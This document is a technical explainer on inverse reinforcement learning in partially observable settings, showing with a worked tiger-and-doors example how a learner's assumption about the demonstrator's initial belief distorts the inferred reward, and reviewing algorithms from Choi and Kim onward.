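# Choosing the Demonstrator's Prior Beliefs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability

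## What does a learner have to assume about a demonstrator who cannot see everything?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. A learner, which may be a computer program or a human analyst, watches a demonstrator make a series of choices and looks for a reward function under which those choices make sense. A reward function assigns a numerical score to each action in each situation. The inference is harder when the demonstrator cannot see the whole situation, because she acts on a guess about the hidden part and the learner has to assume what that guess was.

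Suppose a demonstrator faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with treasure. She could take a small penalty to listen for the tiger first, but she opens the right-hand door without listening. Someone may have told her that the tiger was on the left, or she may have had no idea where it was and not much minded meeting it. Her action fits both explanations. A learner that assumes she knew nothing about the tiger's location will choose the second, and if she had been told, it will wrongly infer that she doesn't much mind meeting a tiger.

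### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Stuart Russell proposed the inverse reinforcement learning problem in 1998, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) quotes his statement of it. The learner has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of the physical environment, and has to determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Russell does not list the agent's beliefs before its first sensory input among the things the learner is given.

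IRL is one branch of imitation learning. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, discuss it alongside behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions directly without inferring their purpose. Inferring a reward takes more work, but the learner can then use it to rank options in situations the demonstrator never faced. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which a team used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a route-preference function with 360 million parameters and then recommended routes with it. Reusing a reward in new situations also makes a mistaken one more harmful, because any error the learner has built into it carries over.

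Rawat and Rust compare IRL with dynamic discrete choice, the branch of econometrics that works on the same problem. Researchers in both fields infer preferences by assuming that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about what their actions will lead to. So they have to assume something about those beliefs from the start, even if they don't state it.

Even a learner that assumes the right beliefs for the demonstrator cannot expect to recover a unique reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every course of action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Choi and Kim give a less trivial example from a tiger problem like the one above, in which cutting the value of the treasure from 10 to 5.68 does not change the optimal behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) states the problem more generally. The learner must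 first assume a model of behaviour, a rule that links reward to action, and even then it recovers a set of rewards rather than a single one. Under partial observability, the learner must also assume the demonstrator's starting belief.

### How the starting belief enters the mathematics

The usual model for these situations is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP: a model of sequential choice in which the state stays hidden and only noisy observations of it arrive. Choi and Kim write it as a tuple of eight parts, ⟨S, A, Z, T, O, R, b0, γ⟩. In the door problem they are:

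- S, the states: tiger on the left, tiger on the right.
- A, the actions: listen, open the left door, open the right door.
- Z, the observations: a sound from the left or a sound from the right.
- T(s,a,s′), the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′. Listening leaves the tiger where it is.
- O(s′,a,z), the probability of observing z when action a has led to state s′. The sound comes from the tiger's door with probability 0.85.
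- R(s,a), the reward: +10 for the treasure, −100 for the tiger, −1 for listening.
- b0, the probability of each state at the start.
- γ, a discount on later rewards. The door problem has none, so γ = 1.

The demonstrator may listen once at most. She then has to open a door, and the episode ends there.

The symbol b0 has two meanings in this literature. Choi and Kim define it as the initial state distribution, the probability that the world starts in each state, and also use it as the agent's initial belief. This is harmless for an engineer who builds both the world and the agent. But for a learner watching somebody else, the two are separate quantities, and only the belief guides what the demonstrator does.

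A belief, written b, is a probability distribution over the hidden states. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, treat it as the agent's subjective probability and point out that it is a sufficient statistic: an agent that has updated its belief properly gains nothing by also remembering its past actions and observations. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

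b′(s′) = O(s′,a,z) × Σₛ T(s,a,s′) b(s) ÷ P(z | b,a)

The sum adjusts the old belief for the action's effect on the world. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely and less to the others. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One demonstrator starts with a probability of 0.5 for each door, listens, and hears a sound from the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so her belief just before the sound is still 0.5 for each door. Her new probability for "tiger on the left" is 0.85 × 0.5 divided by (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5), which is 0.425 / 0.5 = 0.85. A second demonstrator starts out 90% sure that the tiger is on the right. After the same sound, her probability for the left is 0.085 / 0.22, or about 0.39. Although they want the same things and heard the same sound,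 the first now opens the right-hand door and the second opens the left-hand one. A learner that has recorded the actions and sounds can compute every later belief this way, as Choi and Kim note, but it needs a value for the initial belief, b0.

Belief then enters the reward. The demonstrator does not know which state she is in, so the reward that she can expect from an action is an average over the states, weighted by her belief:

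R(b,a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s,a)

Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this looks odd, as if the agent earned a reward merely for believing that things were going well. They answer that the agent updates with a correct model of the world, so its beliefs match the real frequencies and the weighted average is the true expected reward. A designer can reasonably stipulate this about their own agent, but a learner that assumes it about a stranger is making a factual claim that may be false. If the tiger is on the left only half the time but the demonstrator is 95% sure of it, she expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5 from opening the right-hand door, while on average she gets −45. Her choice depends on the 4.5, so a learner that uses the −45 is modelling a different decision from the one she faced.

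The learner observes R only through this average, so b0 affects every inference about R. In the door problem, let p be the demonstrator's initial probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door at once is worth 110p − 100 to her. If she instead listens and opens the door that the sound did not come from, she finds the treasure 85% of the time, which is worth 8.5 − 15 − 1 = −7.5. Even this plan loses on average because she has to open a door eventually. The two plans are equally good at p ≈ 0.84, so with these rewards a perfectly rational demonstrator opens the right-hand door at once only if she starts out at least 84% sure that the tiger is on the left. A learner that has fixed her prior at 0.5 cannot draw that conclusion, and has to explain the act by distorting its estimate of the reward or by treating the act as a mistake.

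Mistakes need a place in the model too. Most learners assume softmax choice, in which better actions are exponentially more likely but the demonstrator sometimes slips:

P(a | b) ∝ exp(Q(b,a) / λ)

Q(b,a) is the total reward that the demonstrator expects if she takes action a at belief b and acts well afterwards. *Showing versus Doing* (2026) uses the version for a fully visible state, where the demonstrator always picks the best action as λ shrinks towards zero and picks at random as λ grows. The probability of a sequence of choices is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices, and a Bayesian learner combines that product with its own prior over rewards. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) applies the same rule to agents who act on beliefs, though its noise parameter α runs the other way, from 0 for random choice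 to infinity for perfect maximisation. Econometricians reach the same formula from different assumptions. In Rawat and Rust's account, each person always takes the best action, and choices appear random because the analyst cannot see some shocks to the reward that the person can see.

With λ = 10 and the rewards above, a demonstrator who starts at 0.5 opens the right-hand door immediately about 2% of the time. One who starts 95% sure that the tiger is on the left does so about 52% of the time. The change in prior makes the same act more than twenty times as likely, even though the reward is unchanged. Evans and colleagues warn against adjusting λ to account for such differences. People's departures from the optimum are often systematic, and a learner that treats a persistent false belief as random noise can infer the wrong preferences.

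### Whose probabilities?

Papers do not always distinguish between three probability distributions. The demonstrator's prior, b0, is what she believes before the first observation. The starting distribution is how often the environment actually begins in each state, such as how often the tiger is on the left in the door problem. The hyperprior is the learner's probability distribution over what b0 might be. Suppose the tiger is on the left in half of all episodes. The demonstrator could still reasonably be 95% sure it is on the left because of a tip-off, and the learner could reasonably put a 30% chance on her having had the tip and 70% on her knowing nothing.

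Evans and colleagues describe an agent by its utility function, its prior over states and a few other traits, such as its noise level. They place a joint distribution over all of these because the learner is uncertain about the agent's uncertainty. In one of their examples, a diner takes a roundabout path to a vegetarian café while a noodle shop is closed. The path is good evidence that she likes noodles if she firmly believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she did not believe it was open.

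The word "uniform" is particularly confusing because it can describe either the learner's uncertainty about the demonstrator's prior belief, b0, or that belief itself. A learner with a uniform hyperprior treats every value of b0 between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so at the stated rewards it allows a 32% chance that the demonstrator is confident enough to open a door without listening. A learner that assumes a uniform b0 is certain that b0 is exactly 0.5, so it rules that possibility out.

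Most work skips the hyperprior and fixes b0 by one of three defaults.

The default uniform prior assumes that the demonstrator initially considered all hidden states equally likely. In *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman chose a uniform starting belief for one example to indicate that the agent "initially has no knowledge of its situation". This is a natural way to represent ignorance, but it depends on how the modeller divides up the states. If the modeller splits "tiger on the left" into "left and asleep" and "left and awake" but keeps "tiger on the right" as one state, a uniform belief over the three states puts the tiger on the left with probability two thirds.

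The true-state default assumes that the demonstrator knew the actual state from the start. Few people would defend this assumption explicitly, but it is built into the ordinary Markov decision process, the fully observed relative of the POMDP, in which the agent sees the state directly. Choi and Kim observe that most earlier IRL algorithms use this model and so assume an omniscient agent, which they consider often too strong an assumption in practice. Psychologists would agree. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) describes the long-standing view that people understand one another partly by recognising that others act on an internal representation of the world, which can be incomplete or wrong.

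The calibrated default sets b0 equal to the starting distribution. It assumes the demonstrator knows how likely each starting state is, but not which one occurred. Kaelbling and colleagues need this assumption for their belief-weighted reward to be the true expected reward. The calibrated default is the same as the uniform default if every state is equally likely at the start, and the same as the true-state default if the environment always starts in the same state. This happens in one of Choi and Kim's test problems, a grid in which the agent always sets out from the north-west corner.

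For example, all three differ if the tiger is on the left in nine episodes out of ten and on the left in this one.

| Default | Assumed b0 for "tiger on the left" | Best plan at the stated rewards | Reward she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5 | Listen, then open the door that the sound did not come from | −7.5 |
| Calibrated | 0.9 | Open the right-hand door at once | −1 |
| True-state | 1 | Open the right-hand door at once | +10 |

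### The standard Tiger benchmark

The door problem simplifies a benchmark that researchers usually call Tiger. Cassandra and colleagues describe the benchmark as a modified version of a classic problem, and Kaelbling and colleagues give it the payoffs and the 85% reliable sound used above. In the benchmark, the agent may listen as often as it likes. After it opens a door, the tiger is placed at random behind one of the two doors and the agent chooses again. For an agent that starts with a belief of 0.5, the best long-run plan is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If the sound is only 65% reliable, the required lead rises to five.

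We use a cut-down version of the benchmark because two of its features make it a poor place to study b0. The random move puts the tiger behind each door half the time, so if the first episode starts the same way, the uniform and calibrated defaults give the same b0 and no experiment can separate them. The move also resets the agent's belief to 0.5 each time a door opens, so its initial belief stops mattering after the first door. In the door problem, the demonstrator gets one episode, at most one sound, and no reset, and the starting distribution can take any value, as in the nine-in-ten case above.

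## How did the first algorithms for partially observable settings set the initial belief?

The first algorithms took the initial belief as an input. Choi and Kim published the first version of their method in 2009, extending an algorithm that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had designed for fully visible states. Around the same time, Henry, Vollmer and colleagues (2010) extended IRL to partial observability for robots that move through crowds with limited sensors.

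In their longer 2011 paper, Choi and Kim give the learner the demonstrator's behaviour and every part of the POMDP except the reward, so b0 is given too. They explain that an analyst who can look up the true states afterwards might obtain T and O by counting how often each transition and each observation occurs. They give no similar method for b0. Counting the starting states would give the analyst the starting distribution, which matches the demonstrator's prior only if the demonstrator is calibrated.

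When the state is visible, a policy assigns an action to each state, and under Ng and Russell's condition it is optimal if no single deviation increases the expected return from any state. The learner can check every state without knowing where the episode began. Under partial observability, a policy assigns actions to beliefs, and there are infinitely many of them. Choi and Kim made the problem manageable by checking only the beliefs that the demonstrator could reach, which depend on her initial belief.

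### When the learner has the whole policy

Sometimes the analyst already has the demonstrator's policy. Choi and Kim give the example of a dialogue system that follows rules written by hand by engineers, although nobody knows what reward would produce those rules. They represent the policy as a finite-state controller, a graph in which each node names an action and each observation determines the next node. In the door problem, the plan to listen first has three nodes. It starts at "listen", then moves to "open right" after a sound from the left or to "open left" after a sound from the right.

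If V(n,s) is the value of following the controller from node n when the true state is s, then its value at belief b is

V(n,b) = Σₛ b(s) V(n,s)

This value is linear in the reward, so each requirement that the controller do at least as well as some alternative is a linear inequality. The learner can therefore search for a suitable reward with linear programming. The initial belief b0 determines the starting node, which is the one with the highest value at b0, and the set of beliefs that can arise at each node. The learner imposes the inequalities only at those beliefs.

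In the standard Tiger benchmark, a demonstrator who starts at 0.5 and stops listening once one side leads by two sounds can hold only five beliefs about the left door: 0.5, 0.85, 0.15, 0.97 and 0.03. A demonstrator who starts at 0.7 moves to 0.93 or 0.29 after one sound, and she holds none of those five beliefs before she opens her first door. A learner that wrongly assumes she started at 0.5 therefore tests the reward at beliefs she did not hold during that time.

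The door problem shows what this does to the inequalities. Let D be the difference between the treasure's reward and the tiger's, c the cost of listening, and p the demonstrator's initial probability that the tiger is on the left. If she listens and then opens the door that the sound did not come from, this plan must be at least as good for her as opening the right-hand door at once, which requires

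c ≤ (0.85 − p) × D

The penalty for listening can be at most 35% of D at p = 0.5 and at most 5% at p = 0.8. With the stated rewards, D is 110, so the limits are 38.5 and 5.5, and the true penalty of 1 satisfies both. But if the learner assumes a prior of 0.5 when hers was really 0.8, it will accept a reward with a listening penalty of 20, even though her behaviour rules that out.

Choi and Kim offer three ways to generate the alternatives that the controller must outperform. The first changes one step of the controller at a time and produces 375 alternatives in the Tiger problem. The second uses a dynamic programming update to build every possible new first step and produces 75. The third uses the witness theorem from POMDP planning to change the response to one observation at a time and produces 39. The reduction matters more in larger problems, such as the navigation problem Heaven/Hell,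 where the first approach would need about 4.6 quadrillion alternatives and the third needs 3,260.

Many rewards satisfy the resulting inequalities, so the learner picks the one under which the demonstrator's policy most outperforms the alternatives, with a penalty for many non-zero rewards. Choi and Kim acknowledge that their inequalities are necessary but not sufficient for optimality, partly because the inequalities don't cover beliefs the demonstrator never reaches.

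### When the learner has only a record of behaviour

More often, the learner has only a record of what the demonstrator did and observed. Choi and Kim assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In the door problem, the features could be finding the treasure, meeting the tiger and listening, and the learner has to find the weight of each. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Set the first belief in every record to b0, and compute the later beliefs from the actions and observations using Bayes' rule.
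2. Average the features over the hidden states at each step, weighted by the belief: φ(b,a) = Σₛ b(s) φ(s,a).
3. Add these up along each record, discounting later steps, and average over the M records to get the demonstrator's feature expectations: μ = (1/M) Σₘ Σₜ γᵗ φ(bₜ,aₜ). Her estimated value under any set of weights is the weighted sum of these numbers.
4. Guess a set of weights, find the best policy for them and compute the feature expectations of that policy, again starting from b0.
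5. Choose new weights that put the demonstrator as far ahead as possible of every policy found so far. Return to step 4 until the best policy for the new weights closely matches her.

A wrong b0 affects all of these steps. Suppose a tip-off has made the demonstrator 95% sure that the tiger is on the left, so she immediately opens the right-hand door, but the learner assumes her initial belief was 50%. The table shows what the learner would calculate at the true rewards with each belief.

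| Quantity | With her real belief (0.95) | With the assumed belief (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure feature | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Tiger feature | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Value of opening the right-hand door at once | +4.5 | −45 |
| Value of listening first and following the sound | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| Best policy | Open at once | Listen first |

Under the true reward, her policy scores 12 points more than the listening plan from her real belief, but 37.5 points less from the assumed belief. The learner therefore looks for weights that fit better, and such weights exist. If meeting the tiger is barely worse than finding the treasure, opening a door at once is the best policy from a belief of 0.5. That policy has the same feature expectations as the learner's reconstruction of the demonstrator, so the procedure can stop there as if it had succeeded, with no sign in the result that the initial belief was wrong.

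More observations do not remove the error from the rebuilt beliefs. Each sound from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each sound from the right divides them by the same number. A belief of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 and a belief of 0.5 means even odds, so if the hidden state is static, the learner's odds are wrong by a factor of 19 after any number of sounds. The practical effect shrinks only once enough sounds have made both beliefs nearly certain.

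The procedure can also go wrong when the learner has the demonstrator's belief right. In the first three steps, b0 describes what the demonstrator believes. In the fourth, Choi and Kim also use it as the distribution of the world's starting state when they compute how often a policy visits each state. The two uses are compatible if the demonstrator is calibrated.

But suppose the tiger is on each side half the time, the demonstrator starts 80% sure it is on the left, and the learner correctly sets b0 to 0.8. She listens once and opens the door opposite the sound. A sound from the left leaves her 96% sure of finding the treasure, and a sound from the right leaves her 59% sure. Half the sounds come from each side, so her treasure feature averages 0.77 over many records. When the learner evaluates the same plan in step 4, it calculates from b0 that 71% of sounds will come from the left, which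 gives an expected average of 0.85. The demonstrator therefore appears to do worse than someone with the same plan and the same prior. In effect, the method relies on the calibrated default even if the analyst chooses b0 to match the demonstrator's beliefs.

### The five benchmarks

Choi and Kim tested their methods on Tiger and four navigation problems. In 1d Maze, the agent moves along a row of four squares and can observe only whether it has reached the goal. In 5×5 Grid World, it can sense nearby walls but not its position. In Heaven/Hell, one of two squares gives a reward and the other a penalty, and the agent can visit a priest to find out which is which. In Rock Sample, a rover decides which of three rocks to sample, using a noisy sensor to judge whether each one is good.

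They evaluate a learned reward by finding the best policy for it and measuring how well that policy does on the true reward. They avoid comparing the reward values directly because similar values can lead to different behaviour. In Tiger, a reward function that assigns 3.05 to listening is numerically closer to the true one than a function that assigns 5.68 to the treasure, even though the second is behaviourally equivalent to the true one. The best policy for the first function scores only 1.02 on the true reward, compared with 1.93 for the second.

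The tests on recorded behaviour used 2,000 sampled belief trajectories per experiment. The table gives their results with a separate feature for each state-action pair. One method compares the estimated values of policies, and two others compare feature expectations directly.

| Benchmark | Starting condition | Demonstrator's value | Loss when the learner has the policy | Value from records, comparing values | Value from records, comparing features |
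|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Tiger's side unknown | 1.93 | 0 | 1.79 | 1.93 |
| 1d Maze | Any non-goal square, equally likely | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 5×5 Grid World | Always the north-west corner | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Heaven/Hell | Known square, heaven's location unknown | 8.64 | 0 | 8.47 | 8.64 |
| Rock Sample | Known square, quality of rocks unknown | 21.11 | 13.42 | −26.42 | 17.83 to 19.05 |

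The methods did well except in Rock Sample. There, the demonstrator's policy was optimal for the recovered reward, so the inequalities had worked as intended. Choi and Kim suspect that the problem was their rule for choosing among the many rewards that fit. On the recorded behaviour, the method that compares values also performed poorly with 1,024 features, most of them redundant. With a compact set of 11, it reached 20.84.

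In Heaven/Hell, the learned reward reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour but misrepresents her motives, even though the learner had the correct b0. The true reward depends only on reaching heaven or hell. The learned reward gives +1 for each move along the demonstrator's route, which goes to the priest first. She made that detour because she didn't know where heaven was, but the learned reward makes the detour valuable in itself. The resulting policy still gets the maximum score in the benchmark. If someone then told the demonstrator where heaven was, she would go straight there, while an agent with the learned reward would still have a reason to visit the priest.

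None of these results shows how well the method would work with a wrong b0. Choi and Kim created each demonstrator by solving the benchmark with a POMDP planner, then gave the learner the same benchmark without its reward, so the two shared b0 by construction. They also measured the value of each learned policy from that b0. To test the effect of a wrong prior, they would have had to use one prior to create the demonstrator and another for the learner. Their list of open problems covers tighter conditions for optimality, better rules for choosing a reward and faster computation, but not where b0 comes from.

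### The assumption in later work

Ten years after that paper, Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, set the initial belief the same way, citing Choi and Kim. They begin every rebuilt belief sequence with the starting distribution μ0 (b0 := μ0), which is the calibrated default.

Their contribution is the learning method rather than the choice of initial belief. Many policies can match a demonstrator's feature expectations, and they choose the one with the highest causal entropy, meaning the one whose actions, given only what has happened so far, are as random as the match allows. They also let an analyst supply rules about the task, such as "never enter a bad state", alongside the demonstrations. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version, applies the method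 to problems with thousands of states.

The starting distribution also enters the learner's side of the calculation. For each state s, the discounted number of visits has to satisfy

μ(s) = μ0(s) + γ × (expected discounted arrivals from other states and from s itself)

So, as in Choi and Kim's method, one distribution stands for both the demonstrator's first belief and the way the world starts.

One of their experiments comes closer to a mismatch in beliefs. In a maze where the learner could observe only nearby walls, Djeumou and colleagues compared a demonstrator with the same limited view to one who could see the true state. They earned almost the same reward, 47.83 and 48.22. But when the learner had no task rules, switching to the fully informed demonstrator reduced the performance of the learner's policy by 57% if the policy had no memory and by 18% if it had some. When a rule required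 the learner to avoid the bad states with probability at least 0.9, the switch barely changed performance.

If a learner reconstructs the informed demonstrator's beliefs from μ0, it assigns her an uncertainty she never had. The 57% drop cannot be attributed to that error alone, because she was also better informed during the rest of the episode and the learner had to act without the information she had used. The experiment measures the combined effect of these differences on the learner's policy, so it cannot isolate the error in b0 or its effect on the inferred reward. The rule about bad states helps by giving the learner part of the goal directly, but it does not correct the learner's model of her beliefs.

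Djeumou and colleagues also had a person steer a simulated robot through a village ten times. When they tested the learned policies from a different distribution of starting positions, the policies still followed routes like the driver's. This is evidence that the policies can cope with a new starting distribution, but it does not test what happens when the learner assumes the wrong prior for the driver. The learner models a robot that sees four grid cells in each direction and labels terrain correctly 90% of the time, which may not match what the driver knew. They list needing to know the transition and observation functions as a limitation, but their list does not mention μ0.

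In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Dynamics from Demonstrations*, Hussein, Begum and Petrik wanted a robot to learn to run teaching sessions for children with autism from demonstrations in which a person controlled it remotely. The hidden state is whether the student is complying. Their POMDP definition doesn't include an initial belief b0, and they say only that the initial state is random. Because solving POMDPs repeatedly takes a lot of computation, they convert the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, learn a reward there and transfer it back to the POMDP.

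They do the conversion in two ways. The simpler version treats each combination of gaze, speech and gesture as a fully visible state. This gives eight states, of which six count as compliant. Beliefs disappear from the reward-learning stage, so the learner has no initial uncertainty to model. It has extended the true-state default to the whole session. The other version divides the probability of compliance into segments, for example 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and makes each one a state. Hussein and colleagues add a separate start state but do not place it on that scale. (They use the label "b0" for the segment at 0% compliance, which has nothing to do with the prior.)

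They compared the resulting policies with those from two of Choi and Kim's methods in sessions with four new participants. In a greeting exercise, the robot chose the correct action 100% of the time with the simple conversion and 93.75% with the segmented one, compared with 87.5% and 89.6% for Choi and Kim's methods. In an object-naming exercise, the figures were 90% and 85%, compared with 80% and 65%. The rewards from Choi and Kim's methods made the robot praise a participant only when its estimated probability of compliance exceeded 99%, so it kept prompting people who had already answered correctly.

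These samples are small, and they measure whether the robot behaved correctly rather than whether the learner recovered the demonstrator's reward. They also provide little evidence about priors, because each session follows a script that opens with a greeting or a question whatever the operator believes about the student. The operator's initial belief can therefore have little effect on what happens. In the door problem, the demonstrator has no script, and her first action can depend entirely on b0.

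Work on POMDPs still normally treats b0 as part of the problem specification. *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (2025) includes b0, explicitly defined as the belief about the initial hidden state, in the model alongside the reward and the transition probabilities. That paper is about inferring hidden states rather than rewards, so it is not evidence that IRL algorithms of 2025 and 2026 make the same choice. Not every earlier method tied the demonstrator's model to the real environment. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) assumes that agents act optimally according to their own model of the task, which may differ from the actual one.

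## What happens to the recovered reward when the assumed prior is wrong?

Choi and Kim's benchmarks could not show how a wrong prior affects the recovered reward, but the door problem is small enough to work this out by hand. The rewards are still 10 for the treasure and −1 for listening, but the learner now has to infer r, the reward for meeting the tiger. The true value of r is −100.

Most of the results depend on how much one sound is worth. Let m be the demonstrator's initial confidence in whichever side she thinks more likely to hide the tiger, so m lies between 0.5 and 1. While m is below 0.85, one sound is worth the same amount that set the earlier limit on the cost of listening, namely

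(0.85 − m) × (10 − r)

and she should listen if this comes to more than 1. Once m reaches 0.85, a single sound cannot improve her choice of door, so it is worth nothing to her however bad the tiger is.

### If the learner assumes she knew nothing

The demonstrator in the earlier example is 95% sure from her tip-off that the tiger is on the left, and she opens the right-hand door without listening. If she had listened and heard a sound from the right, she would still have been 77% sure that the tiger was on the left and would have opened the same door, whether the penalty for finding the tiger was 5 or 5,000. A learner with the correct prior can therefore conclude almost nothing about r from her choice, except that she does not prefer the tiger to the treasure.

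A learner that uses the uniform default sets m to 0.5 and values the sound at 0.35 × (10 − r), which is 38.5 at the true reward of r = −100. The demonstrator chose not to listen at a penalty of 1. If she is rational, 0.35 × (10 − r) can be at most 1, so r must be at least about 7.1. The learner therefore infers that meeting the tiger is nearly as good as finding the treasure. (A demonstrator who slightly preferred the tiger would also skip the sound, so the learner allows values of r up to about 12.9.) If r is instead fixed at −100 and the learner estimates the penalty for listening, it infers a penalty of at least 38.5.

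This conclusion is weaker if the demonstrator chooses by softmax, because the learner can then treat her act as a mistake. The table gives the probability that she opens the right-hand door immediately for several values of r, with λ = 10 as before.

| Tiger's reward r | Probability if she starts at 0.5 | Probability if she starts at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 2% | 52% |
| −50 | 11% | 52% |
| 0 | 30% | 43% |
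| 7.1 | 33% | 37% |

Suppose a Bayesian learner initially considers r = 0 and r = −100 equally likely. After seeing the demonstrator open the door, it assigns r = 0 a probability of 93% if it assumes her prior was 0.5, but 45% if it uses her real prior. The uniform default leaves the learner nearly convinced that the tiger is harmless, even though her action provides little evidence about r.

### If the learner assumes she knew everything

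A demonstrator who really is unsure where the tiger is starts with a belief of 0.5 and gives up 1 unit of reward to hear a sound worth 38.5. A learner that uses the true-state default assumes she already knew the tiger's location, so the sound was worth nothing to her. Because the learner also assumes she is rational, it has to infer that listening does not reduce her reward.

With softmax choice, the learner can estimate how much the demonstrator supposedly enjoys listening. At λ = 10, the unsure demonstrator listens first in about 95.5% of episodes. If the learner fixes the treasure at 10 and the tiger at −100 and fits only the reward for listening, the best fit to her first choices is about +31, three times the value of the treasure. In the standard Tiger benchmark, where the agent can listen any number of times, an agent with that reward would listen forever instead of opening a door.

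When the sound misleads the demonstrator, she opens the tiger's door. The learner assumes she knew the tiger was there, so it infers that she values the tiger at least as much as the treasure.

Over many episodes, the learner sees her choose the treasure's door 85% of the time and the tiger's 15%. If it attributes this split to softmax noise at λ = 10, it estimates the difference between the two rewards as 10 × ln(0.85/0.15), or about 17, which puts r at about −7. The tiger's true reward has almost no influence on this estimate, because the 85% reflects the reliability of the sound rather than her preference. If the tiger's true reward had been −1,000, she would still have followed the sound and met the tiger in 15% of episodes, and the learner would still have estimated r at about −7.

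Steinhardt and Evans describe everyday versions of this error in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. For example, someone walks to a café, not knowing that it has closed. A learner that assumes she knew this will infer that she wanted a walk, when she actually wanted a drink. Psychologists have tested a similar model, which assumes that people are fully informed, against people's judgements of what others want.

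### If the learner assumes she knew the odds

The calibrated default, which economists call rational expectations, allows for uncertainty and uses real frequencies, but it fails when the demonstrator's beliefs differ from those frequencies. Suppose the tiger is on the right in nine episodes out of ten, but someone has misinformed the demonstrator and she is 95% sure it is on the left, so she opens the right-hand door.

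The learner assumes she gave the left side a probability of 0.1, so it calculates that the right-hand door was worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9r to her and the left-hand door 0.9 × 10 + 0.1r. She chose the right, so 0.8r must be at least 8 and r at least 10. Under the uniform default, the same choice would have given a minimum of 7.1. The learner's assumption is better informed about the world than the uniform default, but it leads to a worse estimate of her reward because she had not seen the frequencies the learner used.

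The calibrated default also goes wrong if the demonstrator has not yet learned the true frequencies. Suppose the tiger is on the left nine times out of ten, but she starts with a prior of 0.5 and listens once before opening a door. With a prior of 0.9, one sound could not change which door is best to open, so the learner again infers that listening carries no penalty. In 22% of episodes, the sound comes from the right and she opens the left-hand door. The learner calculates that she still believed the tiger was on the left with probability 0.61, and infers that she wanted to meet it.

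### The direction of the error

The pattern in these cases depends on whether the learner assumes the demonstrator was more or less confident than she really was. The table covers cases in which the learner at least assumes the correct side.

| What she does | Learner assumes too little confidence | Learner assumes too much confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a door at once | Tiger looks less bad than it is, or listening looks more costly | Conclusion is true but weak |
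| Listens first | Conclusion is true but weak | Tiger looks worse than it is, or listening looks less costly, even enjoyable |

The uniform default always falls in the middle column, because 0.5 is the least confident prior she can have, and the true-state default always falls in the right-hand column. Each default is therefore misleading about one of her two opening moves and only uninformative about the other. The uniform default is the greater concern when the people observed mostly act without checking, and the true-state default is the greater concern when they mostly gather information. This division depends on the symmetry of the door problem. In a problem where one mistake is much worse than another, information may be most valuable at some belief other than the uniform one.

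The error in the right-hand column can make a demonstrator look much more fearful than she is. If the learner assumes that m = 0.8 and observes her listening, it infers that the rewards for the treasure and the tiger differ by at least 1/0.05 = 20. This is true, since they differ by 110. If it assumes 0.845, the minimum difference rises to 200 and r can be no higher than −190. At 0.85 or above, no penalty for the tiger is large enough to explain why she listened, so the learner concludes instead that she likes listening.

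*Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) reviews results on "robustness to incorrect priors", which show that, under suitable conditions, an agent that plans with a slightly wrong prior performs only slightly worse. Those results do not carry over to a learner that infers a reward from behaviour. In the example above, the learner divides by 0.85 − m, and the result grows without limit as m approaches 0.85.

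If the learner assumes that the demonstrator was confident of the opposite of what she actually believed, it can infer the reverse of her preferences. It concludes that she knowingly walked towards the thing she was trying to avoid. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. She may believe that it works, she may have picked up the wrong pill, or she may want the side effects. Only the last explanation involves an unusual preference, but a learner that assumes she knew what she was taking and what it did has to choose it.

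### Whether more episodes reveal the error

In the door problem, a wrong prior can fit the data very well, so more data may not expose the error. Suppose the tiger is on each side half the time, and before every episode someone gives the demonstrator a tip that is right 95% of the time. She trusts the tip exactly that much, so her beliefs are perfectly calibrated. The learner has no access to the tips, and both the uniform and the calibrated default set its prior to 0.5.

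At λ = 10 and the true rewards, she listens first in 47.5% of episodes and opens each door without listening in about 26%. A learner that assumes a prior of 0.5 can match all three figures exactly by setting r to about −10. When she listens, she nearly always follows her tip whatever she hears, so about 18% of the time she opens the door that the sound came from. The learner can match that figure too, by setting r to about −11. Both parts of her behaviour therefore lead the learner to almost the same wrong value of r, and unlimited data would only make it more certain of that value.

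The mistake matters when someone reuses the reward. Suppose an agent can either open a single door, without listening first, or walk away for zero reward. With r = −100, it should open the door only if it is at least 91% sure of finding the treasure, but with r = −10, it will open the door whenever it is more than 50% sure.

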